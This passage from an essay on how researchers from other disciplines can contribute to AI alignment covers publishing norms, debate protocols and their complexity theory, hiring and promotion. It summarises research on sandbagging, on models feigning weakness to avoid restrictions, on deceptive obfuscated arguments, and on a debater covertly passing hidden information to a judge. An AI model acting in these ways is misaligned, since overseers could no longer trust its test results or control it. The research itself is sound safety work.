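Newcomers also can't easily tell which claims other researchers accept. A high vote total shows that readers liked a post, but not that anyone checked its argument. The Alignment Journal's founders say that posts often get no deep expert review unless they are among the most popular. Alignment researchers can ask a colleague whether anyone still believes a claim from 2019, but an economist outside the field may not know whom to ask.

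Moving everything into papers wouldn't fully solve this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that looked for independent verification in published alignment papers and found none. The sample was too small to describe the whole field, but the result is a reason not to treat publication as proof that a finding holds.

### Do newcomers rediscover old methods?

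In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe reported that some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability ignore their work. These researchers complain that the newcomers tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage properly with mainstream academic venues. A commenter on Krueger's post had a similar reaction to "semiotic physics", which applies ideas from complex dynamics to language models. The commenter wrote that people on LessWrong discussed it as though nobody had tried such a thing before.

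Citation figures give the complaint some support. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, with the older field of research on metrics for evaluating computer-generated text. Reward-model papers from 2025 cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for evaluation-metric papers from the same year. Work less than two years old made up 62.2% of citations in the first group and 46.8% in the second.

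Papers in a younger subject naturally cite newer work, so these numbers don't prove that anyone reinvented anything. They also come from papers rather than forum posts. Moving from forums to conferences would not by itself make people read older work.

The usual defence of publishing on forums is that academic publishing is too slow for AI. That is a good reason not to wait for a conference, but not to skip a literature search, which takes days rather than months. Authors can also post papers on arXiv without waiting for reviewers.

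A better defence is that writing for academics takes time away from research. One commenter on Krueger's post, who works on alignment full time and draws on neuroscience, thought that for some projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference could cut useful research by half or more. This person compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time working with other climate modellers, in their own jargon. They had also reached many neuroscientists without publishing in neuroscience journals, more than they thought papers would have reached. Another commenter replied that few people in the field are so active in contacting outsiders. Reviewers can also tell an author that an idea is old when colleagues who have read the same posts may not notice.

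Turning a post into a paper can be worth the trouble. One well-known classification of Goodhart's law grew out of forum discussion. It distinguishes four ways a measure can fail, which statisticians and economists would recognise as regression to the mean, extrapolation beyond the data, mistaking correlation for cause, and gaming. One of the paper's authors commented under Krueger's post that the team had greatly rewritten and expanded the material to make a proper preprint, and that the effort was clearly worthwhile.

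### What had improved by 2026

A newcomer no longer has to begin with forum posts. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) has chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action, which scientists from other fields may find familiar. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, covers learning from human feedback, failures in unfamiliar conditions, and methods for testing a system's safety. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that review papers have also become more common in the part of the field that studies how to give AI systems human values.

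Reviews don't always settle the vocabulary, though. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) notes that alignment researchers still divide the field into problems in different ways and use different names for them. Some reviews also leave out the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research and acknowledges that it therefore misses the extensive discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A mathematician who relied on such a review could miss much of the theory, which may be where they could most easily contribute.

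The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and ways of managing those risks. It also points out where experts disagree, so a scientist can use it to learn which claims have wide support. But the report is mainly for policymakers, and nobody could learn enough from it to work on corrigibility.

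Wider use of arXiv has made alignment research easier to find and cite, but has left newcomers far more to read. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a searchable database of nearly 4,000 papers, which a former financial trader new to the field built using Anthropic's model. The trader started with about 350 papers, collected around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it confidently classed as AI safety. Because this method follows citations, it under-represents forum posts. The trader thought that many of the papers, perhaps most, had little substance. An outsider can now find papers on a topic in minutes, but still needs help deciding which to trust.

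The Alignment Journal is the most direct attempt to fix these problems. It plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper, and to publish each article with a reviewer's summary that explains its strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. Articles will have a permanent, citable version. The journal began inviting papers in 2026 and plans to open submissions to everyone in October. It welcomes work that translates ideas between fields even if the results aren't strictly new, so an economist could publish a careful account of what contract theory does and doesn't explain about corrigibility.

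The journal is too new to have replaced the forums. Its initial scope favors work connecting alignment with game theory, statistics, statistical physics or moral philosophy. For now it is unlikely to review papers in cognitive science or mathematical psychology, so many psychologists will have to publish elsewhere.

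## Are there problems an outside expert can start on?

Well-posed problems are the easiest for established researchers from other fields to take up. A well-posed problem has defined terms, so two people who read it will try to solve the same thing. It has an agreed test of success, such as a proof or a score on a fixed set of tasks. An expert from another field can start on it after a few weeks of reading instead of years.

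Established researchers should also ask whether a solution would still matter if views on how AI works changed. A trick that stops one model from cheating may be useless once the company replaces that model. A theorem about what a weak checker can verify stays true whichever company or method succeeds, although people may lose interest in it.

### Why alignment has had so few

"How do we make AI want what we want?" isn't well-posed, because researchers don't agree on what it means for a model to want something. They also disagree about which problem is central. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours about an argument he was having in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable.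 Irving expected a sharp change once systems passed human level, because none of their training data would come from that situation. The main task is to train good behaviour into today's models if Amodei is right, and to supervise work that people can't judge if Irving is right.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a lack of concrete problems may be keeping away extraordinary researchers who already think the subject is important. The author wants alignment researchers to define subproblems, even toy ones, that senior academics can try. A commenter compared this to ImageNet, a contest in which every team's program labelled the same photographs. The commenter suggested that the alignment community create a similar contest and leave academics to win it.

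The post gives no figures, so its explanation of why people stay away is a plausible guess. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications when it published questions sorted by discipline and offered grants for work on them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That fits the post's argument, but the money may have attracted applicants as much as the questions did.

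### From a vague question to a theorem

The question "Can a weak judge supervise a stronger system?" is also vague, but *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns part of it into mathematics. It proposes a game in which two AI debaters answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge, who picks the winner. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debate ends, without knowing everything about either place. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

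To prove anything about the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of practical computation. The researchers gave the debaters unlimited computing power and asked which problems such a judge can settle correctly if both debaters play perfectly.

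On its own, the judge can answer only questions in the class P, those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If one debater supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles such as very large sudokus that are hard to solve but easy to check. Now let Alice make an argument x about a question q, and let Bob make a reply y. Alice wins if she has an argument that the judge, H, accepts whatever Bob replies:

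∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe PSPACE contains far more problems than NP. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

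The proof is only a few lines long because complexity theorists already knew how to write every PSPACE problem as a chain of this kind. They had studied similar contests under other names since 1981.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it in two, and they continue until one number is left.

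| Range in dispute | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check Alice's sums and whether 49 is prime. Since 49 is 7 × 7, Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, while checking every number would take longer than anyone could wait.

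Because human time is limited, later theorists have asked how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to look up only a few pieces of the transcript, a number that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he could always tell which half was wrong. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so an AI debater may know that an argument is false without knowing where the error is.

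People ran into what alignment researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem before theorists described it. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes organised debates between people about physics problems that the judges had not seen. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one winning strategy was to make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the liar would ask where the flaw was.

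Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with another example about primes. The number in the example is the product of two very large primes, which neither debater knows. Both can tell from a fast test that the number isn't prime. Alice claims it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. Bob knows this is false for at least one interval, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being very hard.

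In their new protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. After a set number of rounds, a human judges a claim directly. Until then, the protocol checks each of Bob's probabilities against the ones he gives in the next round. Alice's reward grows with the size of his error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

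Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can only pick one at random, and it is probably true, so Bob is off by just a tenth. If she uses the same trick in the next round, he is off by about a hundredth, so the confusing argument gains her very little. An honest Alice can still win, even if Bob keeps rating her true claims as unlikely. Eventually either Bob or the human judge has to accept the truth, and because the available reward grows each round, her gain then outweighs her earlier losses.

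The guarantee for honest Alice holds only if she has a stable argument, one that small errors don't overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the main conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the main claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one wrong favourable study is enough, and ρ is 50. The protocol may reject a true argument this fragile, which makes it less useful. Its safety isn't affected, because it still doesn't reward a false argument.

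### What a complexity theorist could add

The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of the way the paper defined stability. Three complexity theorists, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin, found the error, fixed it and became co-authors. They could do this because the problem had an agreed test, which was whether the theorem followed from the definitions. It would have been much harder to show an error in a forum post about what AI systems "want".

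The three then designed a better protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity. This quantity comes from query complexity, the study of how few pieces of its input an algorithm has to examine. In their version, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he chooses one of her smaller claims to examine.

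Suppose again that Alice says two-thirds of the studies support a drug, when in fact fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If each claim rests on 99 others and the argument is three levels deep, there are 99³ claims at the bottom, nearly a million. Bob's chance of catching a lie is still at least 1 in 64 (4³), so he needs only a small multiple of 64 attempts. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whereas under the earlier protocol this was guaranteed only on average.

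Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. Further progress will need some theory of how people judge, which a psychologist may be better able to provide than a complexity theorist.

### How far the theorem is from a trained model

Irving and colleagues called their original complexity results analogies, and several assumptions still separate the newer theorems from real AI systems.

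One assumption is that the human judge answers the final question correctly. Judges are sometimes wrong, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that, for some problems that debaters could otherwise learn with at most d mistakes, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run.

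The theorems also show only that a winning strategy exists, not that training will find it. Lechner and colleagues think earlier work largely ignored this gap. They also doubt the PSPACE framing, since even a very advanced AI is unlikely to solve the hardest PSPACE problems. They think its advantage over people will probably come from what it has learned about the world. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they present the work as a study of misaligned incentives.

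A debate may be unsafe even when the judge reaches the right verdict. There are usually many ways to win an honest argument, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among them to serve a hidden aim. In an earlier debate protocol, a debater can slightly adjust its probabilities to pass on information unrelated to the question, while the judge still reaches the right verdict. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

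### A list of questions sorted by discipline

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to write problems like these for many fields at once in its research agenda for the Alignment Project, the grant fund that drew the 800 applications. *Our priority research areas* gives two broad goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute also advises readers there to go straight to their own subject. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, including information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economics and game theory, probability, learning theory, and cognitive science. Others, such as interpretability, are closer to machine learning.

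The institute also looked for outsiders. Irving (2025) posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* on the chat server for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The post advertised a meeting for theorists, including those who had never worked on safety.

Some of the questions are well-posed. The existing proof that Bob has a good strategy in prover-estimator debate relies on an exponential-time algorithm, which quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* suggests that the exponential running time is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. A complexity theorist could start on this after reading two or three papers. The same page also asks which formal definitions of honesty might be useful, a good question but one with no agreed test of success.

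One problem in research on debate is how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Ten studies that share a flaw make an argument less stable than ten independent ones. A statistician may already have ideas about this problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* formalises part of it. Its author doesn't work on debate and posted the result because no debate researcher had checked it. An outsider can start on such a problem alone, but may still need someone in the field to check the answer.

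UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* offers economists a question that builds on a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll. Carroll showed that when an employer doesn't know everything an employee might do, the contract with the best worst-case outcome for the employer pays the employee a fixed share of the output. An employee who prefers some unforeseen action must expect to be paid well for it, and since that pay is a share of the output, the employer does well too. The result assumes that no action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. An AI system might be able to take such actions, so the agenda asks what arrangement is best when making a system safer also makes it less useful.

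Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working on this kind of question in their current posts. They specialise in mechanism design, the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that produce good results even though people have private information and their own aims. The agenda had already suggested their 2005 work as a tool, and they now have a grant from the fund.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary 2026 paper from the project by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, treats an AI system as an agent whose aims and abilities are both unknown. They hope to shape the system's behaviour through incentives without knowing how it works inside, much as an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how a bidder's brain works. Unlike in much of economics, some lies are impossible here. A weak model can't pass a test that is beyond it, although a capable model can fail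 one on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In one of their examples, a developer tests a model and then decides which actions to allow. If more capable models have aims closer to the developer's, the developer can do as well as if it knew the model's aims and abilities perfectly, because capable models earn more freedom by showing what they can do. If more capable models have aims further from the developer's, the developer would want to restrict them more, so they would pretend to be weak. Testing is then useless, and the developer can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

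Bergemann and colleagues call this setting oversimplified. It assumes that a model behaves as if it had stable preferences and responds to rewards accordingly. A developer also can't work out from the mathematics which of the two cases applies. Still, an economist can check the argument without knowing how to train a neural network, and experimenters can learn from it what to measure.

UK AISI says the wider project will also study what the economists call memory design. Developers can make an AI system forget what it has seen, which may allow incentives that wouldn't work on people.

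### Do tidy problems leave out the hard part?

A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* warned that watered-down problems could mislead people into thinking alignment is easier than it is. The commenter also suspected that anyone who could simplify the subject usefully might already have solved the hardest part. In this view, progress in a field without settled methods comes from one person or a close group, not from many people working through a list of problems. The post's author replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that good researchers often know where to stop simplifying.

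The history of debate partly supports both of them. The 2018 theorem assumed unlimited computing power, so it left out obfuscated arguments, which turned out to be a central difficulty. An outsider who had worked only on that theorem would have missed them, because researchers discovered them only through experiments with people. But the formal model later helped researchers say which arguments cause the trouble and prove that some protocols avoid it. Even so, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution.

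He also argued that theory is one of the few ways to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can experiment on an AI far more capable than people, but a mathematician can build a simple model of one and see whether a method of supervision fails even there. A failure is a useful warning, while success is weaker evidence because the real system may differ from the model in a way that matters.

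### What is left for people once AI can prove theorems?

Well-posed problems are also the ones that AI can take over most easily, because a model can make many attempts and a clear test shows which ones worked. In 2026 an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Resolution, an alignment non-profit founded that year, took this as a sign that AI may now be able to do some alignment research too. Irving is its chief scientist. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

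Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI-run research and to use proofs to screen out results that only look like progress. It expects people to keep deciding which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running, because AI models can't yet do this as well as the best human researchers. It suggests the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. The mistake in prover-estimator debate is a small example. Given a definition of stability, an AI system can test whether the theorem follows, but someone still has to decide whether the definition describes the arguments people actually make.

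This makes it harder to start quickly. A complexity theorist can read a few papers and then try to prove a theorem that someone else has stated, but AI is best at that kind of work. Choosing the right definition takes more time in the field, because it requires a better understanding of what worries alignment researchers. But senior scientists, unlike students, have spent decades learning to choose problems. Resolution intends to hire experienced researchers and has no current plans to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring. It is less clear how well judgement formed in another discipline works in alignment.

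## Do an outsider's credentials, methods and publications count?

Good judgement is hard to show on an application form. Economists or psychologists who apply for alignment jobs may have to impress people who don't know the research in their field. If they stay at their university, their promotion committee may be unfamiliar with alignment research.

### What employers look for

In 2026, two rounds of interviews looked at how experienced people enter AI safety. The second, larger round covered 18 professionals who had seriously tried to join the field, and 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, mostly in policy, operations, law and technology. They did not come from research posts, so their experiences are only a rough guide to what a researcher such as a chemist would face. Most came forward after an article about the field's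 hiring problems, which may have attracted people with complaints.

Five of the interviewees involved in hiring described questions that were meant to test an applicant's values but mostly tested familiarity with the community. The questions covered which events applicants had attended, which programmes they had taken part in, and how well they used the field's terminology. A scientist who had thought hard about AI risk on their own would do badly on all of these. Three organisations found outside credentials hard to interpret, and nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. One candidate with ten years in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what. A recruitment specialist had to screen people for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either.

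The hiring process can also be very long. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. These included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. This was more than the candidate would expect for a higher-level job in another industry. Academic appointments can take as long, but senior academics rarely have to sit tests for them.

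Some people in the field also stereotype other professions. Several told a public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The specialist replied that public-health staff constantly have to make decisions about new problems with too little information.

The published requirements for research jobs look more welcoming. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that about half of the company's technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning and about half have PhDs. The first figure doesn't mean that half came from other sciences, because technical staff include software engineers. The page also tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

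Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship in supervised safety research that requires no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. Physicists and mathematicians have done well in it, and more than 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the engineering school's careers office, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. A geometer who has never programmed would therefore have to learn, but wouldn't need a qualification in it.

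Career guides describe similar tests. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind as saying it would probably interview someone for a research engineering job if they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. For theoretical work, the Alignment Research Center looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment. A complexity theorist would already have most of these, while an anthropologist would probably fail both tests. 80,000 Hours says people generally need a quantitative background. Much of this advice dates from around 2023.

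*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, from the training organisation BlueDot, is more encouraging for senior people. It describes the ideal research lead as a recognised expert in their own domain, with publications and collaborations. Employers accept a strong record from outside the field if the applicant also cares about AI risk and, ideally, has made career choices that reflect this. BlueDot adds that employers see its free course as a strong signal of motivation. BlueDot has an interest in saying so, but the course takes only 30 hours, a small commitment for a professor considering a new career.

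Other advice fits established researchers less well. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends starting with a fellowship if you can get one and treating a degree as "the second-class option". This may suit a graduate, but a professor already has the degree and may not want to become a trainee again.

### Is strict screening justified?

Employers have good reasons to be careful. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hired only those who needed little supervision, and they felt they couldn't risk mistakes. They gave the most weight to having worked with the applicant, or to a strong reference from a colleague they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary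 academic references counted for little because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". So a reference from a leading figure in an outsider's subject may carry no weight with the employer.

Employers also have little time for each application. One organisation in the 2026 interviews received 670 for a single job. Reading them for five minutes each would take about 56 hours, and five minutes is too short to find out whether an unfamiliar journal is any good. Résumés have also become less reliable, because applicants can use AI to tailor them to the job. One recruiter spoke to people who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés.

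These reasons justify testing people's work, but not testing whether they belong to the community. One organisation found that applicants with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled, which questions about conferences would not have revealed. A work test has to match the job, though, and one candidate's test measured a different skill from the one in the job description.

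Employers may also underestimate the harm of leaving a job empty. Some interviewees had come across organisations that would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. An organisation that expects dangerous AI within a few years should also worry about losing eight months of someone's work. Nobody seems to have measured the harm from bad hires or from vacancies, so it is hard to say how cautious employers should be.

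The shortage of supervisors creates a similar problem. Many professors have supervised researchers for decades and could eventually ease the shortage, but they would first need some supervision themselves. Each organisation may be right to refuse them, even though the field as a whole then stays short of supervisors.

How much machine learning an outsider needs depends on the job. According to MATS Research, some safety staff at frontier labs build new safeguards into commercial models without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. This takes senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, and an economist's good judgement can't replace them. But the complexity theorists who corrected the prover-estimator debate paper needed to understand proofs rather than large codebases.

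People also disagree about how long it takes to learn the background. In the first round of the 2026 interviews, several people thought a competent senior professional could learn within weeks enough about AI safety for most non-research jobs. A former organiser of an AI safety group doubted this, unless the person had a lot of individual mentoring. One of the organiser's worries was that someone hired for a narrow job might be promoted and have to make strategic decisions. That is a fair reason to care about an applicant's understanding of AI risk, but an employer could test that understanding by asking the applicant to criticise a research plan.

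Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as current fellowships. Others found that even three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently. Many professors could fit a four-week trial into a summer. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. If they are right, experienced outsiders should become more attractive to them, but for now these organisations mostly want people who can run experiments quickly.

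### Do alignment researchers value other methods?

A psychologist who gets a job in alignment may still find that colleagues have little respect for psychology. A behavioural scientist raised this concern in a comment on Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 forum post about discussing AI risk with academics. The commenter's colleagues in psychology, anthropology and economics liked the goal of aligning AI with human values, which many of them research. They asked whether AI safety insiders would respect their expertise and want to collaborate. The commenter had to answer "Probably not", because the field treated technical knowledge of machine learning as a requirement for joining.

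The comment drew on talks with about 30 to 50 academics over six years, so it is useful evidence about what outsiders ask but weaker evidence about how insiders would respond. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) put related questions to insiders. It surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments, surveys and interviews. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical researchers who worked on subjects such as alignment, interpretability and model testing. Another 26 were "sociotechnical" researchers, a group that included psychologists and other social scientists.

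Respondents used a five-point scale to rate ways of studying four risks, including biased decisions by AI systems and human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods. Technical researchers also favoured methods involving people, but their preference was 0.32 points smaller, at about 0.4 points. The preference shrank by a further 0.33 points for future risks. Together, these estimates suggest that technical researchers considered the two kinds of method about equally useful for studying extinction.

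This result is milder than the commenter's "Probably not". But the extinction question included only two methods involving people, which were interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems and working with experts who try to make AI systems misbehave. Neither is much like a psychology experiment, so the ratings don't show how technical researchers would value, for example, a study of the mistakes that human judges make in AI debates.

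Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers. Unfamiliarity may partly explain this. When Bo and colleagues asked what had kept people from doing human research, technical researchers rated uncertainty about the methods at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers. But respondents overall gave higher ratings to lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3). One interviewee had planned a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The small number of human experiments in alignment therefore doesn't show that everyone in the field dislikes them.

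The interviews did reveal some prejudice. One technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, a student in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because they feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Other objections were about quality. One policy manager called existing experiments on how people use AI badly designed and poorly controlled, which are problems a good experimentalist might be able to fix.

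All the respondents already worked in AI safety or ethics, and most were recruited through one conference that welcomes many disciplines. People who volunteered for interviews were probably keener than average on human research. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research, therefore think resistance is stronger than their figures suggest. But some organisations have become more welcoming since the 2022 comment. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, for example, now includes cognitive science.

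### What counts at home

Researchers who keep their university post also need their alignment work to count there. In *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. They recorded which criteria each policy mentioned and weighted the results by the number of researchers in each country.

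| Criterion | Share of policies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Research outputs of any kind | 97% |
| Research funding | 79% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Effect on society | 53% |
| Whether recognised databases list the journal | 43% |
| Interdisciplinary work | 20% |

The mention of a criterion in a promotion policy doesn't show how much weight a committee gives it, and a committee may reward interdisciplinary work without a written rule. Still, an associate professor who spends two years on forum posts could have little that counts under the most common criteria. Promotion rules are much less of a concern for full professors. Lim and colleagues found only small differences between disciplines, so chemists and economists probably face similar rules.

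Creighton University's *Scholarship Expectations for Tenure and Promotion* asks psychologists for at least five peer-reviewed articles or book chapters, with exceptions for outstanding work such as a book from a prestigious publisher. University of Oregon's *Psychology Promotion and Tenure Guidelines* (2011) give more weight to peer-reviewed publications and favour steady publication over bursts. Oregon's department asks outside experts for letters, and is unlikely to recommend promotion if those experts consider the research less than outstanding. A psychologist whose recent work is on alignment would therefore need referees who could judge it.

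Under Sam Houston State University's scoring table, one article in a second-tier peer-reviewed publication earns 4 points, while one or more publications without peer review earn 2. Only the highest-scoring item counts, so ten forum posts would earn no more than a single post, if the committee accepted them as scholarly publications.

Papers at machine-learning conferences may also confuse a committee. Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and their reviewers assess full papers. In many other subjects, a conference contribution is a short talk about unfinished work. Sam Houston State's table gives 2 points for a talk at a leading conference, so a committee that mistook a conference paper for a talk could badly undervalue it. A short note on how competitive the conference is might prevent this.

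These three American universities don't represent all the others, and the Oregon guidelines are 15 years old. Tenure rules matter most to people who don't yet have tenure, so they are a bigger obstacle for mid-career researchers than for senior professors.

### Work that counts on both sides

The safest choice is often to publish alignment research in a journal that the researcher's home department already respects. Bo and colleagues cite, for example, a 2026 paper in *Science* on how AI models that flatter their users affect people's behaviour, and a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* on two types of existential risk from AI. A psychology or philosophy department would easily recognise these journals.

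Publishing in a new journal is riskier, because a promotion committee may prefer one with an established reputation and authors can't publish the same paper in both. The Alignment Journal plans to give its papers the permanent identifiers that universities expect, partly because workshop papers don't count as formal publications for an academic career. It also accepts substantially expanded versions of workshop papers. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is on its advisory board, which may reassure mathematicians. The journal looks for claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, so it suits a theorist better than someone who has tested one model.

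Philosophers can submit to another new venue, the *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy*, which covers decision theory and the philosophy of AI and charges authors nothing. It opened for submissions in August 2026, according to LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026), so it too has yet to establish a reputation.

Grants can also count both in alignment and in a researcher's own department. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI says has £27 million in total support, has made its first 60 awards. A department that rewards research income has reason to value such a grant even if nobody there understands the project. Under Sam Houston State's table, even applying for a top-tier grant earns 4 points, the same as a second-tier article.

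Outsiders who hope to move into alignment later may gain most from writing a paper with someone already in the field. The paper can count towards promotion in their current job, and the co-author can give them the kind of reference that alignment employers trust most. The theorists who corrected the prover-estimator debate paper became its co-authors, which gave them colleagues in alignment without their having to leave complexity theory.

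## What does changing fields do to a research career, and can it be reversed?

A complexity theorist may spend a few months writing one paper with an alignment researcher. They lose more by moving most of their research into alignment. Papers far from an author's earlier work tend to have less impact, and a research group in the original field is hard to rebuild once its grants run out. Economists and data scientists have measured the loss of impact in very large studies, though not for alignment. How much else a researcher loses depends mainly on whether the university keeps their post open.

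### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, a decline they call the pivot penalty. The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015, according to Nature Asia, and the team also studied 1.7 million American patents.

They measure distance by the journals a researcher cites. First they count how often each journal appears in the references of the researcher's earlier papers, then they make the same count for the new paper. If *a* is the list of earlier counts and *b* is the list for the new paper,

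distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

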